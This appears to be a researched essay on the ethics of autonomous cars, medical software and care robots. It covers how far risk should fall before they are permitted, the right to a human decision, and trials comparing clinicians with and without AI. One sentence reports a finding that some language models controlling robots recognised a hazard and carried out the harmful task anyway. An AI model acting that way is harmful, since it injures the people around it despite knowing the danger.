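The best-known estimate of the lives lost by delaying driverless cars comes from RAND's *The Enemy of Good*. In it, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing sales once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 possible futures the researchers examined.

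In one scenario, autonomous cars go on sale in 2020, are about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035, and account for 80 percent of American travel after 40 years. In another, they go on sale in 2040, already nearly perfect, and reach 80 percent of travel in 30 years because buyers trust them sooner. The early cars save 1.1 million lives by 2070, compared with 580,000 for the late cars. The early cars become nearly perfect only five years before the late ones do, so much of the difference comes from how long people take to replace their cars.

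These results are not forecasts, because the model calculates deaths from its users' own assumptions about how fast the cars improve, how fast they spread and how much they increase travel (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*). The comparison also starts with a car that is already safer than the average driver, so it does not support releasing one that is more dangerous than that driver. Kalra thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a driverless vehicle company and said that this had not influenced the work.

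A crucial assumption is that cars improve mainly by driving a lot on public roads. The blog post *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* likewise says that every public mile carries some risk but improves the system. Kalra and Groves found that waiting would cause few or no additional deaths if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but they thought such improvement implausible.

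Waymo's record makes it seem less implausible that a car can become safe before it is widely deployed. The company learned on public roads with a small fleet in a few cities, and built its record over less than 0.01 percent of the distance Americans drive in a year. This weakens the argument for selling a barely safer car so that it can learn from its customers. It strengthens the argument against holding back a car that already has a good record, because estimates of the lives lost by waiting no longer depend on a guess about future improvement.

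### Fifty-five saved and fifteen lost

Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city of a million, and machines would kill 60. Of those 60 people, 45 would also have died under human driving, and 15 would have lived. Switching to machines would therefore save 55 people and kill 15 others, resulting in 40 fewer deaths a year.

Crash statistics show only the net reduction of 40 deaths. Nobody can identify the 55 people who were saved, but the families of some of the 15 who were killed may learn from a car's logs that it made a mistake no ordinary driver would make. This may be one reason people demand so much of machines. North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* cites a survey in which only 18 percent of people were comfortable with driverless cars that were as safe as the average driver.

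Each of the 15 could object that she would have lived if the city had kept its human drivers, just as each of the 55 could have objected that she would have lived if the city had adopted the machines. The same kind of objection applies to almost any change to traffic. A new roundabout that halves the deaths at a junction also changes when every car arrives, so some of the people who die there would have lived without it. Driverless taxis would change the timing of so many trips that nearly all of the 60 might be people who would otherwise have lived, and nearly all of the original 100 might be saved. There would still be 40 fewer deaths, and it is hard to see why a change in who dies should make the machines less acceptable.

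The victims have a stronger complaint if the manufacturer could easily have prevented their deaths. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90 percent but cause all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs. The lives saved do not excuse leaving that fault in place, since the manufacturer could fix it and still save those lives.

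### Judging risk before and after the event

Philosophers disagree about when to judge a risk, and the dispute is sharpest within contractualism. This is T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if nobody could justify it to each person affected. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates the dispute with the example of ten million people who live under flight paths but never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts.

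If we judge air travel beforehand (*ex ante*), each person can object only to a tiny risk, which counts for less than what a traveller would lose if flying were illegal. If we judge it afterwards (*ex post*), we compare that loss with the severe injuries that about ten people are predicted to suffer. Losing an arm is worse than losing a holiday, so the victims could reasonably reject air travel even though nobody yet knows who they will be.

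Before anyone has died, the driverless cars look good for everyone if the risk is equal, because each resident's yearly chance of dying falls from 10 to 6 in 100,000. That includes the 15 who will die. Looking back, 15 particular people have lost their lives because of the change. But 55 other people would die if human drivers were kept, whereas travellers would lose only their trips if flying were banned. The 55 have as serious an objection as the 15, so the 15 cannot veto the machines as the people under the flight path could veto aircraft. Many people would then choose the option with fewer deaths. The 15 would have a much stronger case if the machines only made rides cheaper.

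The *ex post* view seems to forbid flying and much of ordinary life, but the *ex ante* view has a weakness too. Endörfer calls it callous, because it can justify only compensation discounted by how unlikely the injury was. If a lost arm is worth a million dollars and the risk is one in a million, each person at risk gets a dollar, and the man who loses his arm gets nothing more. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, also rejects the *ex ante* view and wants contractualists to judge risk *ex post*. It makes sense for a regulator to ask both whether each person's prospects improve and what it will owe to the people who are hurt.

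### When pedestrians pay for passengers' safety

The claim that everyone gains is false if the machines shift risk from one group to another. Suppose 800,000 of the city's people mostly ride and 200,000 mostly walk.

| Group | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with machines | Yearly risk per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ride | 80 | 32 | Falls from 10 to 4 |
| Mostly walk | 20 | 28 | Rises from 10 to 14 |
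| Whole city | 100 | 60 | Falls from 10 to 6 |

The machines still save 40 lives, but the walkers are worse off even before anyone crashes. Comparing people one at a time doesn't necessarily protect the walkers, because each rider's risk falls by 6 in 100,000 while each walker's rises by only 4. The walkers' case is stronger because the city has other options. Suppose the cars could bring walkers' deaths back down to 20 by slowing near crossings, which would add two minutes to each ride. If they didn't slow down, riders would save two minutes by putting walkers in greater danger of death, and it is hard to imagine a walker accepting that.

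Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They also cite a European Commission report under which no category of road user should face more harm than before. Applying this rule without exceptions would go too far, since it could block a fleet that saved thousands of lives because the risk to motorcyclists rose very slightly. The rule works better as a presumption that a manufacturer can overcome by showing that it has no reasonable way to remove the extra risk. According to Waymo's figures, injuries to cyclists have fallen along with everyone else's, so there is no sign that risk has shifted to cyclists.

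### Risk without consent

Koopman and Widen also object to endangering today's road users for the benefit of future ones, as a company does when it puts immature cars on the road because they will improve. Pedestrians become something like subjects in an experiment, but unlike volunteers in a drug trial, they have not agreed to take part and cannot leave.

The usual reply is that nobody consented to human driving either. Newly licensed teenagers practise among strangers, and pedestrians cannot opt out of meeting them. This reply works only if the car is already no more dangerous to bystanders than the drivers it replaces, because existing danger does not justify adding more. The reply also does not justify secrecy, because people who cannot refuse individually can decide together through a council or parliament only if they can see the crash records and stop the trial.

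Patients differ because they can usually refuse, and they bear most of the risk themselves. A woman may reasonably choose prescription software that is slightly less reliable than a good doctor because she can use it tonight, as long as she knows the difference. She keeps the right to refuse it even if it proves safer than the doctor. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues for a right to demand AI that outperforms people and a duty to use it. She cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to keep a human decision-maker, and considers such choices irrational. Some may be, if patients overestimate how accurate doctors are. But a patient who knows the figures and still prefers a person may want something besides accuracy, and her choice usually harms nobody else.

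Each domain has people who can refuse the autonomous system and people who can't. A passenger can refuse to ride in an autonomous taxi, but a cyclist beside it can't refuse the risk. An unconscious heart patient can't refuse a shock. At home, a resident can turn down a lifting robot, but a visiting nurse may have to work beside it or lose her job. She should therefore have the same protection as the cyclist, so the robot must not put her at more risk than she would face lifting the resident herself.

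### Permitting, preferring and banning

A state can permit a machine, encourage people to use it or ban the human alternative, and each step requires stronger evidence than the one before. To permit a driverless car, the state needs good evidence that the car is no more dangerous to others than human drivers in the same operating conditions, that no group bears an avoidable increase in risk, and that the manufacturer fixes known faults. A mistake at this stage is fairly easy to reverse because nobody has had to give up driving.

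Before the state encourages driverless cars through tax credits or public contracts, it should also compare them with other ways of saving lives. Koopman and Widen imagine a driverless fleet with 10 percent fewer deaths only because every car has automatic emergency braking, while the driving software makes the cars more dangerous. In that case, the state should subsidise automatic braking instead of driverless cars. Waymo's safety advantage over new human-driven cars suggests that its software does contribute, but a city would still need to know whether spending the same money on safer crossings or better buses would save more lives.

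A ban on human driving needs much more justification. Bhargava and Berkey set four conditions: driverless cars must be as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, serve people's purposes equally well and put others at less risk. They have in mind level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere a person can, while Waymo's are level 4 and drive only in certain areas and conditions. Waymo's crash record doesn't justify banning a farmer in a snowy county from driving her pickup, because she cannot use a Waymo. A city centre with plenty of driverless taxis could meet the conditions much sooner.

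Even then, Bhargava and Berkey would not ban all human driving immediately, because many people could not afford to replace their cars. They would first ban the production and sale of new ordinary cars for public roads. Sparrow and Howard also expect a gradual change, perhaps through a law against manually driving a car that can drive itself.

Bhargava and Berkey compare a ban on human driving with compulsory vaccination, because each person who takes part also protects others. A ban would also be less intrusive than a compulsory injection. They cite estimates that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10 percent of vehicles, 9,600 at 50 percent and 21,700 at 90 percent. Each percentage point would therefore save about 110 lives a year up to 10 percent, and about 300 between 50 and 90 percent. However, Waymo's cars have had low crash rates while driving almost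 entirely among human drivers. If most of the safety gain does not depend on what other people drive, the comparison with herd immunity is weaker, and the case for a ban has to rest mainly on the crashes that human drivers cause.

A state could start with the most dangerous drivers, an approach the North Dakota article also favours. A court could let a man with several drunk-driving convictions travel by driverless car instead of leaving him with no car. The court would only need to know that the driverless car is much safer than he is, not whether it is safer than a careful driver.

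Aviation has a rule of this kind. Lobel points out that airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. The rule covers one task in specified conditions, and the pilots remain in the cockpit.

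## Deciding which choices must stay with a person

Even when a machine causes fewer deaths than the people it replaces, people can object that a human should make the decision. Many people who would trust software to brake for a child would not let it decide when to switch off a child's ventilator, even if it predicted recovery better than doctors do. In law, this objection takes the form of a right to a human decision, the claim that a human must make certain decisions about a person or be available to review them. Philosophers have tried to explain what such a right would protect.

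### Contesting, opting out and excluding machines

*The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sorts the legal proposals into three forms: letting people contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, letting them opt out beforehand so that a person decides, and barring machines from certain decisions. For prescription software, a physician would reconsider refused renewals, patients could choose a doctor's appointment instead, or automated renewals would be banned.

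Driverless cars fit this scheme badly. A pedestrian cannot contest a car's decision in time to avoid a collision, and he cannot opt out of the traffic around him. Only a ban on driverless cars would guarantee that a human makes the driving decisions that affect him.

According to the conference paper, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed some form of the right. The paper also lists several practical problems that need solving first. One is that it is sometimes unclear whether a person or a machine made a decision. For example, if software recommends a renewal and a physician approves it from a long queue, the decision could count as either the physician's or the software's.

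### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The best-known version of the right is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. In *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany traces the rule to a French law of 1978.

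A company may still automate a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the result. Human intervention is essential because a company could otherwise use software to handle every objection. The rules are stricter for health data, whose use normally requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

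In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having one firm run the software and another act on the result. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects.

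The judgment matters for medicine because much medical software officially only recommends. Shany would likewise extend the human right to recommendations that people routinely follow. A hospital could not then avoid the rule by having a doctor sign whatever the software proposed.

Vos (2024), in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, doubts that such rules can work. Sir Geoffrey Vos gave this lecture as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. He reports a French judge's warning that officials can satisfy the law by signing a long schedule of decisions prepared by a machine, because checking each one would take more time and money than they have. The SCHUFA judgment gives people an argument against this practice, but they would still have to prove how heavily the official relied on the machine. Legislation passed in 2025 loosened Britain's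 version of Article 22 to allow most automated decisions if there are safeguards, but kept the stricter rule for sensitive data such as health records.

### Whether a braking car or an insulin pump makes a decision

Article 22 clearly covers prescription software, because the software uses a named patient's data to grant or refuse her a medicine. If Doctronic's software ran without human review in the European Union, the company would normally need the patient's explicit consent and would have to let her ask a person to reconsider the result.

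An insulin pump also uses one known patient's data, and a wrong dose can kill her. The wording of Article 22 does not limit decisions to approvals and refusals, so each adjustment of the flow could count as a decision. The pump could still be lawful because the patient can consent to it and can suspend it or ask her clinic to change its settings.

Article 22 applies much less clearly to a car that brakes for a pedestrian. The rule concerns personal data, meaning information about someone who is identified or could be. A camera image of a face may qualify, but to brake, the software only needs to detect that something the size of a person is moving into the car's path. The GDPR's own examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement, are very different from braking. If braking did count, only legislation could authorise it, because the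 pedestrian would have no contract with the carmaker and would not have consented. EU law already requires automatic emergency braking in new cars, so it would be odd to conclude that it also prohibits such braking in principle, although no court seems to have ruled on the question.

UNESCO's member states agreed in their 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which is not legally binding, that people may choose to hand over control to AI systems in limited contexts but, as a rule, should not cede life and death decisions to them.

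On a broad reading, a life and death decision would be any choice that could kill someone, including how hard a car brakes and whether an implanted defibrillator delivers a shock. The defibrillator would then need an exception, despite its good record. On a narrower reading, it is a decision about whether a particular person should live or die, such as whether to withdraw life support. The narrower reading fits the words "as a rule" better because it would leave few exceptions to explain.

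### Is there a human right to a human decision?

Shany argues that the right to a human decision is well on its way to becoming a human right. It would then belong to everyone, nobody could lose it, and states would have to respect it and protect it against companies. As evidence, he points to its spread beyond Europe. China's 2021 data protection law lets people reject some fully automated decisions, and an African Union convention with a similar right came into force in 2023.

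The moral part of Shany's case rests on AI's lack of humanity. People can use existing rights to complain of bias, secrecy or the lack of a remedy, but he thinks they cannot use them to complain that a machine is unable to feel empathy or to regard someone as more than a collection of data. His proposed right would cover health treatment but not trivial matters such as the content of a social media feed. It would let machines make important decisions as long as a person supervised them effectively or could hear an appeal.

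The laws Shany cites mostly agree that purely automated decisions are a problem, but agree much less on what people should get instead. Some ban these decisions, some let people opt out, and some only offer an appeal. Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, allows a fully automated decision if somebody has considered the affected person's views. Shany acknowledges these differences. In 2023 he used the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as evidence, but he later said it had been abandoned.

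He also proposes a right to human contact in areas such as medical treatment and the care of older or disabled people. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, includes a similar right to choose a person over a robot, unless competing legitimate grounds override it. In home care, the right to human contact may matter more than the right to a human decision. A woman who lives alone may be happy to let a robot decide when to vacuum but still want a person to help her wash.

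*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) is the most thorough sceptical treatment of a general right to have a person decide. It examines four possible grounds for the right and concludes that none supports it: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the way the state reasons, and wider effects on society. Huq, an American law professor, writes about government decisions, such as who gets bail or welfare, so his arguments need some adjusting for cars and medical devices.

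He thinks machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. It went back to relying on human judgment and found far fewer.

Huq takes the interests of the person affected more seriously. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq argues that one corrected mistake does not show that human review reduces errors overall, since reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. He would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, one from a system that is accurate and protects privacy, equality and due process. The Regulatory Review's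 *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) goes further and suggests that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions where these are better.

Better calibration would have helped Taylor if the database had been corrected before she applied, but it would not help an applicant whose problem nobody had thought to put in the database. A human reviewer is useful to that applicant, who can give the reviewer information the system did not collect. This supports a right to contest a decision, even if Huq is correct that it does not support keeping machines out of such decisions.

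Huq also limits his conclusion. He thinks machines are suited to predictions based on plenty of past data, but not to decisions with an ethical component. His scepticism therefore gives little support to using software to decide when to end treatment.

### Vos's range from pensions to life support

Vos tries to identify which decisions need a person. He places mechanical ones, such as calculating a pension or damages for an injury, at one end of a range. He expects people to become fairly relaxed about machines making these, especially if they can appeal to a human judge. He puts legal advice and ordinary judgments in the middle. The far end includes decisions such as whether to take a child from its parents or switch off a life support machine, and how far provocation should reduce the blame for a killing. He says these depend on human empathy, which machines lack.

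Sir Geoffrey Vos's later speeches still distinguish decisions that need human judges from those machines could make. New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) reports his view that human judges must be central to final decisions affecting people's lives. In a speech on the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary website (2026), he adds that letting machines decide run-of-the-mill legal questions is far quicker and cheaper.

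In the 2024 lecture, Vos considered a new fundamental right to "material human consideration" of decisions that require empathy or emotional intelligence. He admitted that it would be hard to determine which decisions qualify, because a purely mathematical award of damages may greatly upset an injured pedestrian. He also thought relying on consent would be pointless, since companies would collect it as routinely as they do for website cookies.

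Empathy seems to be the wrong test. A doctor can feel great sympathy for one family and little for another that is angry with her, but her decision about life support should not depend on that sympathy. Each family needs her to consider what matters to the patient and to be able to explain her conclusion to them.

### The argument from moral reasons

In a 2015 article about autonomous weapons, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that a machine's decision to kill would be defective even if it were correct. Extended to all decisions about life, the argument runs roughly like this:

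1. Whoever decides whether a person lives or dies should do so for moral reasons, such as that person's worth or wishes.
2. Only a moral agent can act for moral reasons.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. So a machine's decision about someone's life lacks something it should have, even if a good person would have decided the same way.

To support the first step, they imagine a racist who fights in a just war because it lets him kill people he hates. He might obey every rule of war and still be the wrong person to send. The defect is a reason against using the machine, though saving enough lives could outweigh it.

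The third step is hard to deny for a braking system, but less obvious for a language model that can write a thoughtful moral case for almost any choice. However, Sun and colleagues found that some models controlling robots recognised a hazard and carried out the harmful task anyway, which suggests that a model can produce a moral reason without acting on it.

Most of the dispute is about the first step. It isn't clear that a machine acting without reasons of its own is as objectionable as a racist soldier acting for bad ones. Skydivers carry a device that opens the reserve parachute if they are falling too fast near the ground. Nobody thinks a rescue by this device is defective because it did not value the skydiver's life.

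A defender could answer that the parachute's designers valued it, and that their reasons are enough. The same reply works for a good deal of driving software. An engineer who programs a car to slow down beside parked vans, because a child might run out, has acted for a moral reason months before the car meets the child. But designers' reasons can only cover what the designers could decide beforehand, which includes whether a car should brake for everyone but not whether a man they have never met would want to stay on a ventilator.

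Another reply is that people often decide without moral reasons too. A driver who brakes suddenly acts by reflex, and a doctor who approves forty prescription renewals before lunch may hardly think about any of them. This is a fair objection to comparing a real machine with an ideal doctor. It does not show that moral reasons are unimportant, because we can criticise the doctor for not thinking and ask her to do better. Still, a patient gains little from a rule requiring a human decision if the human does not consider the patient's case.

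### The argument from dignity

The argument from moral reasons concerns what is missing in the machine. The argument from dignity concerns what happens to the person. Ulgen (2017), in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, bases it on Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means to an end. Her argument is mainly about weapons, and it can be set out for other decisions as follows:

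1. Every person has a worth that no benefit to other people can replace.
2. To respect that worth, whoever decides about a person's life must be able to consider her case, hold back if necessary, and answer to her as an equal.
3. A machine can do none of these things.
4. So leaving such a decision to a machine treats her as an object, whatever the result.

The argument is strongest for weapons, because the machine's purpose is to kill the person it selects. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian it failed to detect, the death serves no purpose. Steering into someone to save others would come closer to treating that person merely as a means, which is one reason for the German ban on weighing lives. Ulgen accepts machines for defined tasks in closed settings where they need no discretion. A hospital pump probably meets that description, but a car on a city street operates in a much less closed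 setting.

The second step is too demanding if it applies to everything that can affect a person's life. A hospital does not insult its patients by using smoke detectors and automatic fire doors, which do not consider anyone's case. It would insult a patient if it could not be bothered to send a person and let a machine answer a question that calls for attention to her in particular.

A human decision does not guarantee dignity either. Huq points out that it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine one's failings and pass judgment quickly, perhaps out of dislike. He thinks an impersonal machine might sometimes be kinder. For example, a patient who has to explain why she stopped taking her antidepressants may well find a machine kinder than a new doctor. Huq also warns that "dignity" is vague, and cites a survey that found five meanings of the word in the opinions of US Supreme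 Court justices.

Consent answers the dignity argument better than it answers the argument from moral reasons. After a patient agrees to the defibrillator, the device still has no moral reasons for shocking her. But the shock carries out her own plan for staying alive, so it is hard to say that anyone has treated her as an object. This holds only if she understood the device and could have refused it, and the routine click that Vos expects does not meet those conditions.

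### Four decisions compared

The arguments for leaving a choice to a person count for little in emergency braking. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres every second, so people would die if someone had to approve each stop. The moral reasons are also simple enough to settle beforehand, since the car should brake for anyone in its path. People should still make the decisions behind the software, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, because there is time to think about these.

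A person has time to decide on a routine prescription renewal, but most of the decision consists of checks that a doctor can specify in advance. The patient can also choose between the software and a doctor. A general ban on automated renewals would be hard to justify if the software were safe enough. Patients should still be able to reach a physician who can change the result, because they may know something that the software's questions did not cover.

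This right would not protect her from every error. She is likely to contest a refusal, but if the software wrongly renews a drug that is harming her, she has no reason to complain because she got what she wanted. Huq raises a similar concern that if people review only one kind of result, the remaining errors may be unevenly distributed. Someone therefore has to check a sample of approvals too. A request for a higher dose because the pain is getting worse, or because the patient no longer sees a reason to go on living, is not routine and should go to a person.

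Software might estimate that a patient on life support has a 4 percent chance of waking up. Whether to continue also depends on whether the patient would want every chance of recovery or would hate to spend years in that condition. Doctors usually have days to find out, and withdrawing life support cannot be undone.

Courts already treat the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment as more than a technical question. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) quotes the judge Leonard Hoffmann in *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland*, the English case that allowed doctors to stop feeding a man who had permanently lost consciousness. Hoffmann wanted to convince ordinary people that the decision rested on "acceptable ethical values" as well as precedent. In its 2015 judgment in *Lambert and Others v. France*, the European Court of Human Rights considered whether French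 law took account of the patient's earlier wishes and the views of those close to him, and whether a court could rule in cases of doubt.

The best argument for letting a machine decide for a patient is that relatives often misjudge what the patient would want. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that people chosen to speak for a patient predicted the patient's wishes correctly in 68 percent of cases. Software trained on a patient's messages and past choices might do better, and if so, doctors and families should consider its prediction. But the patient may have changed his mind after his daughter was born, or told his friends one thing and his wife another. A person has to judge what the evidence shows about his wishes, talk with the family and take responsibility for the decision.

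When a woman with dementia heads for the front door at night, a robot can talk to her and call for help by itself, because people can agree on such mild steps beforehand. A person should decide whether to stop her, because that depends on things that are harder to put in a rule, such as whether she is frightened or has somewhere to go. There is too little time for a hearing, but enough to reach someone by phone.

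A person should therefore decide on any restraint. A robot that briefly holds the door shut under a plan the woman helped to make is carrying out an earlier human decision, but someone must then take over. The law must also limit the care worker's decision, because a tired care worker might lock the door for her own convenience. Requiring a person is still worthwhile because the woman can plead with the care worker, who can reconsider.

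A person's decision matters most when there is time to make it, when the right answer depends on what the affected individual values, and when that individual has not already given an answer. These conditions, not the seriousness of the outcome, explain the difference between braking and life support, since both can decide whether someone dies. Lobel criticises lawmakers for demanding more human involvement as the stakes rise, even in fields where automation works well, and the braking case supports her criticism. The risk of a permanent mistake is a further reason to wait for a person.

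Under these conditions, a device can be left to make one decision on its own while a person makes another about the same device. An implanted defibrillator should shock a failing heart without waiting for anyone's approval. But if the patient is dying of cancer and the shocks would only make her last days painful, she and her doctor should decide whether to switch off the shocks.

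## Checking whether human oversight improves the result

A right to have a person make or review a decision helps only if that person can spot and correct mistakes. Most of the evidence on whether people can do this comes from medicine, where doctors sometimes make a good program's results worse.

### What an overseer needs

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports four conditions for human oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The overseer must understand the system, have the power to intervene effectively, have enough self-control to act on her own judgment, and share the aims of the oversight. In practice she needs information, time, skill, authority and a reason to intervene, and lacking any one of these can make the others useless.

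A physician reviewing prescription renewals may have only the information the software gathered, and if she has 200 to clear in an hour, she has 18 seconds for each. Even a person with the authority to intervene may not improve the result. In Austin, a remote worker who had the power to keep a Waymo waiting gave it wrong information about a school bus.

People can lose skill once a machine does most of a task. At four Polish centres, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres began using it. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so factors other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

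People overseeing a system can easily forget why they should intervene. If a care worker must write a report every time she overrides a robot, but never has to explain why she accepted its decisions, she will probably accept them.

### Approving, monitoring and auditing

| Arrangement | When the person acts | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | Before it takes effect | Any error the person notices | It is slow, and approval becomes routine |
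| Monitoring with power to stop | While the system acts | Harm that develops slowly enough to interrupt | Attention drifts |
| Auditing a sample | Afterwards | Repeats of the same error | The first victims are already hurt |

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses the common terms "human in the loop" for someone who actively takes part in decisions and "human on the loop" for a supervisor who steps in when necessary. Human oversight of fully autonomous systems consists mainly of audits and of people who can stop the system or answer its requests.

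How much the person can change also matters. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner, which might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the trip with her step by step. They think the step-by-step approach has the most potential for safety, partly because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. But this approach also makes it harder to tell afterwards whether the driver or the machine was responsible for the result.

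Audits miss rare errors unless the sample is large. Suppose software makes ten dangerous renewals in a month and physicians check a random 10 percent of all renewals, the upper end of Utah's plan for Doctronic. The chance that they check none of the ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With a 5 percent sample, it is about 60 percent. But finding one error can lead to a correction that protects every later patient, which rarely happens when a supervisor finds a single doctor's mistake.

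### Comparing people, AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (measured by Hedges' *g*), but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

Combining people and AI produced better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, people with 55 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. On bird pictures, the AI also scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a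 task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the analysis to cover generative AI, which writes text or makes images. They used AI agents to find and code 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was the same: people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and the researchers' checks of the agents' work were small. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

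### Clinicians working with AI

In one of two trials that used the same written cases and scoring, 50 physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour, half of them with access to GPT-4 (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, access to the model made no significant difference to the physicians' scores, although the model alone scored much higher than the physicians who worked without it.

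Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), then redesigned how clinicians and AI worked together. Seventy clinicians and a customised GPT-4 analysed a case separately, and the software wrote a comparison of their conclusions. Some clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others afterwards. Both groups improved, but neither scored higher than the AI alone.

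*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. Three radiologists checked children's X-rays for intussusception, in which one stretch of bowel slides inside another and can lose its blood supply.

| Task and measure | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases, 2024 (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
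| Written cases, 2026 (mean score) | 75% | 87% | 82–85% |
| Bowel X-rays: sick children detected | 49.7% | 81.7% | 47.6% |
| Bowel X-rays: healthy children cleared | 77.1% | 81.7% | 93% |

The radiologists working with AI would miss about 52 of every 100 sick children, while the AI alone would miss about 18. Among 100 healthy children, the radiologists would raise 7 false alarms and the AI alone 18. Involving the radiologists therefore made the results more accurate for healthy children but less accurate for sick ones, which does more harm than good when the condition is an emergency.

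Heart specialists also failed to benefit fully from accurate software. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested software on ultrasound scans of 100 patients with a severely narrowed heart valve. The software identified all 100, but five cardiologists who used it diagnosed the condition no more often than without it. However, they agreed with one another more and referred more patients for further tests, so some patients might still have been diagnosed later. Some of the researchers work for the software's vendor.

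Doctors can also improve accuracy. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes research by Lam and colleagues (2025) in which physicians' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians revised their answers after seeing the AI's assessment, and their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The largest trial here, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), randomised 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each scan in the group without AI. In the other group, AI marked suspicious areas and assigned each scan to one or two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reports that screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and that both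 methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. AI also reduced screen-reading work by 44 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The trial is good evidence that AI helps radiologists, but it can't show whether a radiologist was still necessary, because no group had AI alone.

Better decisions don't always make patients healthier. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reported that clinicians with an AI adviser at Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. A randomised trial followed with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not doctors (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). ReachMD reports that treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2 percent of patients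 whose clinician had the AI and 2.0 percent of the others, even though clinicians with the AI kept better notes and planned treatment better. Treatment failures were rare, and longer-term benefits could still appear.

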